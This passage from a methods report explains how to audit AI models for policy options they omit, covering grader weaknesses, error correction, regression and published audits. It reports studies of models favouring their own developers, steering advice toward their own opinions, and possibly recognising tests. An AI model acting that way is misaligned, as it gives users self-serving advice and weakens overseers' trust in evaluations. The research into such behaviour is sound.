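A *volunteered* option appears in an open answer. A *recognised* option is one the model describes correctly, but only when someone asks about it by name. To test for recognition, the analyst asks what each policy involves and where it is in force, using a new chat each time so that earlier answers can't provide hints. A yes-or-no question such as "Is heroin-assisted treatment a real policy?" is a poor test because the model can simply agree. Asking about a few invented policies also helps. If the model describes those just as confidently, its descriptions of real policies are weaker evidence that it recognises them.

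The table gives invented results for four of the overdose options. Each figure is the number of chats out of 100 in which the option appeared or the model described it correctly.

| Option | Asked for five | Asked for ten | Asked for five, then "What else?" twice | Described correctly when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone distribution | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Enforcement against traffickers | 4 | 72 | 81 | 100 |
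| Heroin-assisted treatment | 0 | 9 | 34 | 97 |
| Compulsory treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 95 |

Lack of space explains most of the gap for enforcement. Heroin clinics are rare rather than missing, and a minister who keeps asking has about a one in three chance of hearing of them. Compulsory treatment is the most interesting case, because the model could describe it and had room for it but almost never offered it unprompted. If the model had been unable to describe it, the likely cause would have been a lack of information, and the remedy would be to supply that information rather than change how the model selects options.

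Models are worse at listing a set than at recognising its members, so an option that a model recognises but doesn't volunteer isn't necessarily one it is suppressing. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in tasks with no political content. When GPT-5.1 judged whether each of 15 words met a rule, one at a time and without a reasoning step, its F1 was 0.93. When it had to list all the words that met the rule, its F1 was only 0.67, even though every candidate was in the prompt. A gap that is much wider for one kind of option than for another could indicate bias.

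Reasoning before answering almost closed the gap in the word task, where the model could apply the rule to each word in turn, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 both ways. No such rule generates every remedy for overdose deaths, so the researchers' other main task, writing tests for computer programs from a description, is probably a better guide. On that task, reasoning cut the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. An analyst should therefore run the audit with the reasoning setting that ministers actually use.

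### Why graders overlook omissions

Checking 300 answers for ten items each is tedious, so analysts usually give the job to a model grader. Models are surprisingly bad at identifying what an answer leaves out, although that is the obvious thing to ask the grader.

The best-known evidence comes from June 2025. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its reasoning mode, had an average F1 of 69.6 percent, with 96.0 on numbers but only 40.0 on code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2. A very simple program could have scored 100 by comparing the two versions.

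Inserted lines were far easier to find. Three of the models scored at least 86 percent on those, and nearly 100 percent in poems. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that the *attention* mechanism, which lets a model refer back to earlier parts of a text, has nothing to refer to where a line is missing. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. This raised the three models' scores by an average of 35.7 percent in relative terms. With the verbal marker, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning went from 66.9 to 83.3. An auditor can't use this remedy directly, because placing the marker requires already knowing where the omission is.

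Models also tended to do worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, so a policy list that lacks a single important option may be harder to catch than one that lacks many.

Newer models have replaced all 14, and the website for the benchmark, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, doesn't list their successors. Other tests suggest that newer models still struggle to notice omissions. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar task on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that absence detection was still "far from ceiling", while insertions were again easier to spot. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used 452 pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered that the part was not visible in 46.9 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70.1 percent.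 Three people scored 97.6 percent. Noticing a missing part in a picture is a different task from noticing a missing policy in a list, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better at both, but an analyst shouldn't assume so without a test.

### Asking about each option in turn

Chen and colleagues explain that an open request for omissions is hard to answer because the reviewer must first think of the missing item, which the author of the list has already failed to do. A reviewer can check a wrong item more easily because it is already on the list.

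They tested this by giving GPT-5.1 answer lists for the word task and asking it to correct them. It removed planted errors 94 percent of the time, but it also removed something from 64 percent of the lists that were already correct. It restored missing words 64 percent of the time and added words to 54 percent of the correct lists, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. A grader that flags nearly every answer as incomplete will seem to find many omissions, so an analyst should always include some answers known to be complete.

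In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a better method on notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A grader scored both notes in each pair against a transcript of the consultation. Random scoring would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. Eight versions of an ordinary grader did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one was missing. Changing the instructions or asking eight times instead of once helped a little, but never enough to make a grader useful on a single note.

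Grading worked better when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. On pairs kept back for testing, this method rated the flawed note lower in 79 percent of omission cases, compared with 53 to 65 percent for the best ordinary grader. About a third of the gain came from having the list, and the rest came from making the grader give a separate verdict on each fact instead of one score for the whole note.

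Even this method missed most omissions when the grader saw one note at a time, as it would in practice. The most sensitive version flagged 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6 percent of the complete ones. Policy audits should be easier because a policy analyst has a reference list before grading starts, whereas Fox and colleagues' graders had to infer what a note should contain.

For each answer and option, the analyst can ask the grader a question such as "Does the answer mention premises where people take their own drugs with trained staff at hand? If so, quote the passage." Defining the option this way prevents the grader from accepting "safe spaces for drug users" as a match, and the quotation lets a person check a "yes" in seconds. Ten options and 60 answers require 600 such questions.

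*MissingBench-Verified* suggests that this method can also fail. Its models were asked about a particular part of an object and still often reported a missing part as visible, which may be because the part is usually there. Graders may likewise mark an answer about overdoses as including naloxone when it doesn't, because such answers nearly always do. This is another reason to require graders to quote the passage that mentions the option.

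The verdicts should stay separate after grading rather than be averaged. In Fox and colleagues' study, each note had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changed the average. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 21 percent of the omissions in the test set, while a threshold on the average caught 8 percent. Even when coverage is 9/10, the minister may want to know that the missing option is methadone.

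People need the checklist too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing draft messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. Readers who ask only whether a policy answer seems complete will probably do no better.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a good grader makes mistakes, and they matter most for rare options. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real mentions that it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of answers without the option that it correctly marks as lacking it. The observed mention rate combines real mentions that the grader caught with false ones that it imagined:

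observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader reports heroin clinics in 10 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7 percent. In 1,000 answers, about 67 would mention the clinics, and the grader would detect 53 of them. It would also report them in 47 of the other 933, so nearly half of its 100 reports would be false.

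With this grader, an option that never appears would still have an observed rate of 5 percent, so a missing option can look like a rare one. If the observed rate were 2 percent, the formula would give a negative result, which means either that the specificity estimate is too low or that the observed rate fell below 5 percent by chance.

People have to label a sample of answers by hand to estimate the two error rates, and a small sample gives imprecise estimates. If the grader wrongly reports the clinics in five of 100 answers that don't mention them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. With that uncertainty alone, the true mention rate could be anything from zero to 10 percent. For rare options, a better method is to have a person check every answer in which the grader reports a mention. In the example, that person would read 100 answers and confirm 53. Dividing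 53 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives about 66 in 1,000, close to the earlier estimate, and the result no longer depends on specificity.

The analyst should estimate error rates separately for each option, because uneven errors can look like political bias. Suppose naloxone and police enforcement each appear in half of the answers, but the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 for naloxone, which has a distinctive name, and 0.70 for enforcement, which answers describe in many ways. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the observed rates would be 50 percent for naloxone and 37.5 percent for enforcement. An analyst who skipped the correction would wrongly report that the model mentions enforcement less often than naloxone. The same applies to graders that score views instead of policies, such as the automated version of OvertonBench.

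### Testing whether omissions follow a pattern

Once the mention rates are reliable, the analyst can test whether the model tends to leave out options of a particular kind. *Logistic regression* estimates how a yes-or-no outcome, here whether an answer mentions an option, depends on several of the option's properties at once:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = a + b1 × direction + b2 × foreignness + b3 × departure + b4 × evidence + b5 × prevalence

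Here *m* is the option's mention rate, m / (1 − m) is the odds of a mention, and *a* is a constant. Direction runs from −1 (appeals mainly to progressives) to 1 (appeals mainly to conservatives). Foreignness is 1 if only other countries use the option and 0 if the asker's own country does. Departure is a rating of how far current law and spending would have to change. Evidence is an expert panel's rating, and prevalence is the logarithm of the number of countries that use the option. People with different politics should rate direction, and raters should assign all ratings before seeing the model's answers.

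Each coefficient describes the effect of one property when the others are equal. If b2 is −1.1, being used only abroad multiplies the odds of a mention by e^(−1.1), or about a third. An option that would otherwise appear in half of the answers would appear in a quarter. If the margin of error around b2 excludes zero, and the analyst has measured evidence and prevalence reasonably well, then weak evidence and low prevalence don't fully explain why foreign options are missing.

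A variable for which side favours an option would miss omissions that affect both sides equally, so the analyst can add another for how strongly the sides disagree about the option. A negative coefficient on this second variable would show a preference for uncontroversial options.

Ten overdose options are far too few for this test. With five or six properties and ten options, the regression can fit almost any pattern, and ten thousand more answers wouldn't help because they would describe the same ten options. Direction and prevalence are also correlated here, because nearly every country prosecutes traffickers while few have consumption rooms or heroin clinics, so the analyst can't tell whether a model prefers conservative measures or common ones. Forty policy problems with ten options each would be more realistic. The analysis should also treat repeated answers about one option, and options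 for the same problem, as related. Chen and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they treated their sample as 164 programming problems rather than thousands of solutions.

### What controlling for prevalence can hide

A gap doesn't count as bias by omission if limited space or weak evidence explains it. The definition has no such exception for rarity, so an analyst needs a reason to control for rarity. The usual reason is fairness to the developer, since a model may mention common policies more often than rare ones regardless of their content.

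A policy's prevalence depends partly on earlier agenda setting. If a model leaves out heroin clinics because few countries have them, it passes on the effect of whatever kept them off other governments' agendas. A regression that controls for prevalence attributes the omission to prevalence and may show no bias against foreign or unfamiliar ideas.

It is therefore best to run the regression both with and without prevalence and publish both results. Suppose that being used only abroad multiplies an option's odds of being mentioned by 0.2 without prevalence in the regression and by 0.8 with it. The first figure describes what the minister is likely to miss. The second suggests that the model omits foreign options mostly because it tends to repeat common ones. A developer could reasonably cite the second figure in its defence, but the minister's list would still contain just as few foreign options.

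Controlling for evidence can hide something too, unless the panel's ratings separate poorly tested options from those that have failed.

Comparing the answers that Swiss and Austrian ministers get avoids some of these difficulties, because the evidence for an option and its worldwide prevalence are the same for both. But the comparison can't detect options that the model leaves out for everyone, so the regression is still needed.

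### Fixing the list and the analysis beforehand

Every choice described above gives an analyst some room to reach a preferred result. Adding drug checking to the reference list after seeing that the model never mentions it lowers coverage, and removing compulsory treatment raises it. An analyst may do either in good faith, since people notice a gap more readily when it fits what they already suspect. Wolfinger's complaint that researchers could find nondecisions wherever they looked would also apply to such an audit.

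The remedy is to publish the reference list, the ratings, the wordings, the number of answers and the main regression before collecting any answers. The list should also come from outside the model. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to list the members of a set ten times and pooled the results, the combined lists contained at most 55 percent of the members, and having the model check its own suggestions didn't produce a reliably better list. They had registered the opposite prediction in advance and reported that it was wrong, which makes the finding more credible.

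Analysts should specify in the plan how they will count empty answers and refusals. In Gringras's *IatroBench*, whose design was also pre-registered, GPT-5.2 gave no response in seven of the 60 scenarios. If a model refuses six of 60 overdose questions and recommends naloxone in all the others, its naloxone mention rate is 90 percent when refusals count as omissions and 100 percent when the analyst drops them. Either rule is defensible, but an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the model look better or worse.

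Fox and colleagues used a program that rewrote a grader's instructions and kept the versions that scored best on 20 consultations. One rewrite gained 5.2 points on those 20 but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 consultations the program had never used. To check that improvements carry over to new cases, a policy analyst can refine the definitions and grading questions on ten policy problems and save the other thirty for the final test.

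The plan should also limit how many patterns the analyst tests, or correct for the number. One comparison in Fox and colleagues' study gave a result that chance would produce only about 2 percent of the time. But it was one of 24 comparisons, and correcting for that raised the figure to 54 percent. An audit that tests four kinds of bias in six models also involves 24 comparisons, so without a correction, the analyst should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5 percent threshold.

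An analyst can still report options that nobody thought to put on the reference list. If drug checking turns up in a few answers, for example, the analyst can describe it separately as a late discovery and add it to the list for the next audit.

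## What audits have found models leaving out

Few published audits checked models' answers against a list of policy options fixed in advance. Most compared the answers with something else, such as web search results or the researchers' own idea of a good answer. An apparent omission is more convincing if a different comparison would also reveal it.

### Cautious advice on the environment

An early audit by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, published in Environmental Research Letters in 2025, tested four chatbots from 2023, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the team wrote 14 prompts about the evidence for environmental problems, their causes and consequences, and possible solutions. Three researchers separately put each prompt to all four chatbots for each of nine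 problems, from climate change to marine plastic, producing 1,512 answers. The team coded the answers for types of bias described in earlier studies and counted how often particular words appeared.

The chatbots mostly proposed modest changes that would not upset the economic or political order. They partly blamed businesses but hardly mentioned investors, and they relied mainly on governments for solutions. They also tended not to connect environmental problems with social justice. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

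The team had no list of environmental policies to check the answers against. It judged that a good answer should include radical solutions, but others might disagree. A list of policies in force wouldn't include a radical idea such as degrowth, in which rich countries deliberately produce and consume less, because no national government has adopted it. Three answers per question are also too few to show that a chatbot never mentions an option, since one absent from all three could appear in as many as 63 percent of answers. The overall pattern is more reliable because it draws on all 1,512 answers.

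Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness and education, despite "overwhelming evidence" that raising awareness doesn't work. This finding doesn't depend on favoring radical change. If Van der Ven is right about the evidence, weak evidence can't explain why the chatbots left out other measures.

Another study, *Comparing advice on climate policy*, rated ChatGPT's climate advice much more favourably. It gave ChatGPT the questions from a global survey of experts and found most of its answers informative, and less biased than those of experts from various disciplines. Both studies could be right, because survey questions usually name the policies they ask about, so the answers can't show which ones a chatbot would leave out unprompted.

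*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) also repeats the finding about investors, citing earlier work rather than new evidence, and suggests that models may favour individual responsibility over that of companies. But in van der Ven's word counts, the chatbots most often held governments responsible.

### Climate and homelessness advice from newer models

*Narrowing the Horizon* comes closest to repeating this work on newer models. It prompted 29 models 50 times with each of 64 versions of a request for a solution to the climate crisis or a way to adapt to it. Eight model families appeared in three versions: a *base* model, which has only learned to predict text, a post-trained model of similar size, and a larger post-trained one. The study used the base models as the reference to measure what became more or less common after post-training. The other five models were ClimateGPT, which is trained for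 climate questions, and small or fast models from four leading developers, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku.

A model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand. Post-training made renewable energy much more common in the answers, and made nuclear power, social and political change, and alternative economic systems less common. The study describes renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of its answers (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying those odds by 45, the study's estimate for large models, would give odds of about 11 to 1. The topic would then appear in 92 percent of answers, which is less than five times as often.

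The leading developers' models generally followed the same pattern, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the older post-trained models did. Asking them to brainstorm varied solutions before answering helped only a little. They still hardly mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less often.

The researchers then tested 16 of the models on poverty and homelessness. Post-training multiplied the odds that a model would mention retraining workers by about 11, and a universal basic income by about 27. It divided the odds for landlord reform by about 22, and for pension reform by about 27. These results don't fit well with the view that models simply favor the status quo, because a basic income would be a major change that governments have mostly tried only in pilots. Many countries, however, already limit rents or evictions. An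 analyst who based the reference list on existing policies would therefore consider it more serious to omit landlord reform than to omit alternative economic systems.

The main weakness is that the prompts asked for a single sentence, usually about the best or most promising solution. A topic may be missing only because the model ranked something else first. Base models also gave vaguer answers. One called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", which is not specific enough to count as a policy option. Some of what post-training removed may therefore have been little use to a minister.

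The preference for technology also appears outside climate policy. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of creative ideas, found that different models' proposals clustered around digital and technological solutions. Prompts designed to make individual ideas more original didn't remove the overlap.

### Conservation advice from a few rich countries

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about restoring damaged ecosystems, 1,000 times each. The agency's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* reports that more than two-thirds of the answers relied on the expertise of male academics at American universities. The answers mentioned restoration in 145 countries, but only 7 percent of the evidence came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, and 2 percent from Indigenous and community projects.

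With 30,000 answers, these figures are unlikely to be due to chance, but they describe only one chatbot at one time. How to interpret them also depends on what they are compared with. If most published research on restoration comes from rich countries, a chatbot that summarises the research will mostly cite those countries. Danilo Urzedo, who led the study, instead compares them with official restoration pledges, most of which developing countries have made, and by that measure 7 percent is very low.

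The choice of comparison matters even more for the study's finding about trees, which made up almost 92 percent of the plant life ChatGPT mentioned. Grasslands, savannahs and drylands hardly appeared. According to Urzedo, tree planting also receives most of the international money for restoration, so an auditor who compared ChatGPT's answers with what governments and donors do would find little bias. An auditor who used the evidence instead would still see a problem, because planting trees in places that aren't naturally forest can degrade the soil and make water scarcer.

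### Left-leaning recommendations

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States on subjects such as Social Security, immigration and criminal justice. GPT-4o mini then labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning recommendations predominated for every conversational model. The base models also leaned left, but generally less.

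The conservative Manhattan Institute published the report, and the result suits its politics. But Rozado also tested the models without relying on a model's judgement, by comparing their text with two-word phrases typical of each party's speeches in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. All the conversational models wrote more like Democrats. He applied the same method to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results agreed well with an independent rating of each outlet's bias (a correlation of 0.80). He concedes that the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English.

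Rozado's labels describe only what the recommendations contained, so they don't show what was missing. A list of mostly left-leaning items might still include the main conservative options, and he had no reference list to check this against. The phrase counts are slightly better evidence of omission, because a model that rarely writes "balanced budget" probably doesn't recommend one often. Newer models have replaced those he tested.

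In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which considerations models weigh most when they evaluate economic policy. The models gave public debt more weight when evaluating tax policy than monetary policy, but they leaned left overall. The test can't show which taxes a model would suggest to a finance minister, because the models judged policies the researcher described.

More recent studies give less reason to expect a strong party lean. Bruinsma and colleagues found no clear party preference in the models they tested before the Swedish election. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that all the models it tested steered advice towards their own opinions, but more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on public policy. Both studies measured which way the models' answers leaned, so neither rules out that the models omit one side's options more often.

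### Positions that models won't express

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tested which political positions models will express. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. Each of 27 models wrote a short essay on every statement, both without an assigned role and in each of eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call the area that a model's positions cover on the two scales its Overton window.

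The windows ranged from 0.3 percent of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and eight models covered more than half. Newer models often had much wider windows. Llama 4, for example, covered 50.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for Llama 2. But the views that newer models expressed without a role were generally further towards the liberal left. Even when given a role, most models didn't express strongly authoritarian views of the left or right, or views that combined free markets with social liberty.

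Azzopardi and Moshfeghi can't tell whether a model was unwilling to take a position or bad at playing the role. They don't report which statements caused the difficulty, and they acknowledge that more samples would have given more precise boundaries for the range of positions a model will argue for. The essays also show only what a model will write when told to, so a model with a wide range might be able to argue for compulsory drug treatment but never suggest it to a minister unprompted.

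### How varied models' answers are

Wright and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. Thirty of their 155 topics were general subjects such as nuclear weapons, and the rest were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, once from memory and once with passages from web pages. The 1.7 million responses contained about 70 million factual claims.

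The variety of those claims increased over the three years in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 made the largest gains. But every system's claims were less varied than those in the top web search results. The search results averaged the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims per topic, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger because the search results were a less complete sample.

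This comparison applies better to a large population than to a single minister. It means that many people reading different web pages would encounter more varied claims than many people asking a model in different ways. But one person who reads a single page may learn less than they would from a chatbot's summary.

Wright and colleagues found that giving models web pages to draw on increased the variety of the models' claims by about 70 percent on average. The gain was larger for topics from some countries, including the United States, India and France, and closely followed the variety of the search results for each country. The searches were run from the United States, which may have put other countries at a disadvantage.

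Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Small models may instead score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts different claims whether or not they are true. *Narrowing the Horizon* also found less variety in larger post-trained models, but its filter for relevant terms wouldn't remove every bad idea either. So it is too early to advise a minister to use a small model.

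For eight of the countries, Wright and colleagues also checked which claims appeared in English Wikipedia and which in the local-language version. In five countries, the models' answers reflected English-language knowledge significantly more than local-language knowledge. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction. All the questions were in English, so asking in the local language might narrow the gap. But a foreign minister who asks in English about another country's policy could easily miss what people there have written about it.

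Kirsten and colleagues counted facts rather than options, and found narrow results even where there is little dispute about what belongs on the list. In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, their example models produced only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 others exist.

Models also favoured different answers, so asking two models may produce a wider list than asking one twice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argues that all models give nearly the same answers, which would make asking a second model less useful. In its best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper had no comparable human responses, and that better prompting can make answers more varied.

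The objection applies to policy audits too. If ten civil servants, each limited to five measures against overdose deaths, all left out heroin-assisted treatment, the same omission by a model would be less surprising. It would still matter to a minister using the model to find options the civil servants had missed.

### Advice on health and legislation

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared the mental health treatments that 41 models offered freely with those they rated highly when asked about each one. It presented the same clinical information in three ways, because clinicians, caregivers and patients may all ask for such advice. The models largely recommended treatments that they also rated well, but the content and length of their recommendations changed depending on who was asking and how they asked.

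The comparison needs no list of correct answers, so an analyst could easily adapt it to policy by asking a model for remedies for overdose deaths and then having it rate all ten options. But a model that recommends only options it rates highly may still leave out others it rates just as highly. And if a model wrongly gives heroin-assisted treatment a low rating, the omission will look consistent with that rating.

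*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave models Romanian Senate bills and compared their output with the official explanatory memoranda that accompanied the bills. It found that invented content was a greater risk than a stable political lean, and that the amount varied with the task and with how well the training data covered the subject. However, a memorandum normally makes the case for its bill, so this comparison could count it as a fault if a model suggested a better alternative.

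### Advice that affects the developer

If a minister asks how to regulate AI, the model's developer has a financial interest in the answer. Evidence about how models discuss their developers is therefore relevant, though it doesn't show which regulations they would suggest. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of prompt, such as asking whether a story was correct or what it meant for the company's reputation. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, based on its language, content and completeness.

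Finke and Casper accounted for some companies getting worse news than others and some models being more favourable to every company, so they counted a model as partial only if it was unusually favourable towards its own maker. On a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (the maximum), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They had registered the analysis in advance, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the four results. They found no significant partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

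In one example, a user gave DeepSeek's model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable.

For all four companies, the newest model tested was the least partial. Newer models may in fact be less partial, but they may also be better at recognising tests. The bigger limitation for an audit of omissions is that every prompt included the story, so the test couldn't measure whether models would bring it up on their own.

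An analyst could test advice on regulation in a similar way by asking models from several companies how a government should regulate AI. Restrictions on publishing model weights, for instance, would hurt Meta and DeepSeek more than companies that keep their weights secret. If models from those two companies mentioned such restrictions less often than other models did, but mentioned other rules just as often, the analyst could reasonably suspect self-interest. Because this test compares models with one another, the analyst also wouldn't have to decide how often a good answer should mention the restrictions.

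Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career or investment to choose, or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. That may be sensible advice, and the researchers don't call the result bias, because nobody can say how often AI should appear.

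Their salary test is better evidence of bias. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 percent. In the real records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more than matched jobs without AI titles. If models also overvalue AI in policy advice, they may include it in a list of five measures and leave out a better one. Van der Ven suggests in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that advertising could one day let oil companies sponsor a chatbot's description of climate solutions.

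### Which way the gaps run

The table shows how well the main findings would hold up against a different reference.

| Finding | Original comparison | Would it survive another one? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are narrow | Web search and lists of known answers | Probably, though officials' own lists might be narrow too |
| English-language and rich-country sources dominate | Local-language Wikipedia for Wright and colleagues, and the countries named in the answers for CSIRO | Yes, unless the new reference has the same gap |
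| Landlord reform is rare | Base models | Probably, because many countries regulate rents or evictions |
| Radical environmental solutions are rare | The researchers' judgement | Not against existing policies, but perhaps against public opinion |
| Recommendations lean left | A model's labels and the language of Congress | Unclear, because Rozado didn't count missing options |
| Models favour their own makers | Other companies' models and news stories | Unclear, because the prompts supplied the stories |

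The evidence is strongest that models give narrow answers and that English-language sources dominate. Studies that compared the answers against quite different references all found them narrow, including OvertonBench, which asked Americans whether the answers represented their views. The findings on language matter most to ministers outside the English-speaking world. A Swedish minister who asks what others have done would be wise to ask in more than one language and to use a model that searches the web.

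Rozado found that models lean left, while van der Ven and colleagues found their suggestions too timid about economic change. Both findings would be right if models favour mainstream progressive measures. A list with renewable energy and job retraining may look left-wing to a conservative and timid to a supporter of degrowth. A model that favours such measures would leave out options from both ends of the political range, as the minister's answer does.

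*POW* supports only part of this explanation. Most models wouldn't express strongly authoritarian views even when told to, but many would express radical left-liberal ones. These models may therefore be willing to write radical left-liberal views but not volunteer them. Testing this would require counting how often models mention options from both ends of the range on the same policy problems, which none of these studies did.

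## Why options go missing and whether it changes decisions

Suppose an audit finds that a model almost never mentions heroin-assisted treatment to a minister. The model may not have learned about the treatment, or it may rank the treatment too low to include. Later training may have discouraged the model from mentioning it, or a company or government may have restricted the subject. The answer may also have been too short to cover it. The remedy depends on the cause, since adding training text would help if the model hadn't learned about the treatment, but not if it had been instructed to avoid the subject.

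| Possible cause | What the analyst would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the option | Wrong or vague descriptions when someone names it | A correct description |
| It knows the option but ranks it low | A correct description, and mentions late in long lists | Frequent mentions by the base model |
| Later training discourages the option | A much lower mention rate than in the base model | An equally low rate in both |
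| A company or government has restricted it | Mentions that depend on the app, country or language, or that vanish between the reasoning and the answer | The same result wherever and however the model runs |
| The answer is short | Mentions as soon as the user asks for ten options | Absence even from a list of twenty |

An option may be missing because the list was too short or because the model doesn't know about it. These causes are the easiest to check, the first by asking for a longer list and the second by asking about the option by name. Causes can also combine. A model might initially rank heroin clinics low, and later training might push them lower.

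Restrictions are harder to trace. A company can put them in the standing instructions it gives the model, in a separate filter that blocks finished answers, or in the training itself. If the model's weights are public, the analyst can run it without the company's instructions and filter. If a missing option then reappears, the instructions or the filter caused the omission. If it stays missing, training is the more likely cause, but the answers alone can't show whether the developer meant to remove it.

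### Comparing a model before and after later training

*Narrowing the Horizon* found that post-trained models mentioned nuclear power and landlord reform less often than base models did. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the options. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, argues that the people who compare answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, even when the alternatives are equally good.

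A mild preference of this kind can almost eliminate an option. The standard training method rewards answers that raters like but penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The best solution to that trade-off is

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the rating of answer *y*, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the rating combines the answer's real quality, u(y), with a bonus for familiarity, α ln p_before(y). The solution becomes

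p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Suppose a base model that must name one measure picks naloxone 80 percent of the time and heroin clinics 20 percent, and raters consider both equally good. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3. Cubing the two probabilities gives 0.512 and 0.008, which rescale to 98.5 percent for naloxone and 1.5 percent for heroin clinics.

An analyst can separate this general narrowing from a dislike of one option by comparing options that were equally rare before training. If the base model mentioned heroin clinics and drug checking equally often, a general preference for familiar options should reduce both by about the same amount. If drug checking still appears in 2 percent of answers after training but heroin clinics appear in none of 300 answers, something specific to the clinics probably counted against them. The cause may be a developer's guideline, the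 raters' politics, or their judgment that the clinics are a worse idea.

General narrowing is also easier for a user to undo. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models for several answers with a probability for each made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. A minister's staff could try the same request, although it may not work as well for policy lists as it does for stories.

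### Comparing languages

If a model mentions an option in one language but not in another, it can evidently produce the option, and differences between its training texts in the two languages are a likely explanation for the omission. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a study published in Nature in May 2026 in which researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people don't generally consider China one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

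The researchers concluded that American models are vulnerable to foreign controls when their training data includes text that governments have influenced. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. A state that censors its newspapers for domestic reasons may therefore narrow a foreign model's answers years later, without the developer choosing to do so.

This makes it hard to separate ignorance from restriction. If Chinese-language newspapers rarely discuss a policy because the government forbids discussing it, a model trained on them may rank the policy low in Chinese. The immediate cause is a lack of text, but that lack results from a restriction. The comparison shows the analyst where to look. The analyst then has to examine the training text or, if the developer won't release it, the kind of text it probably contained.

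### Comparing the reasoning with the final answer

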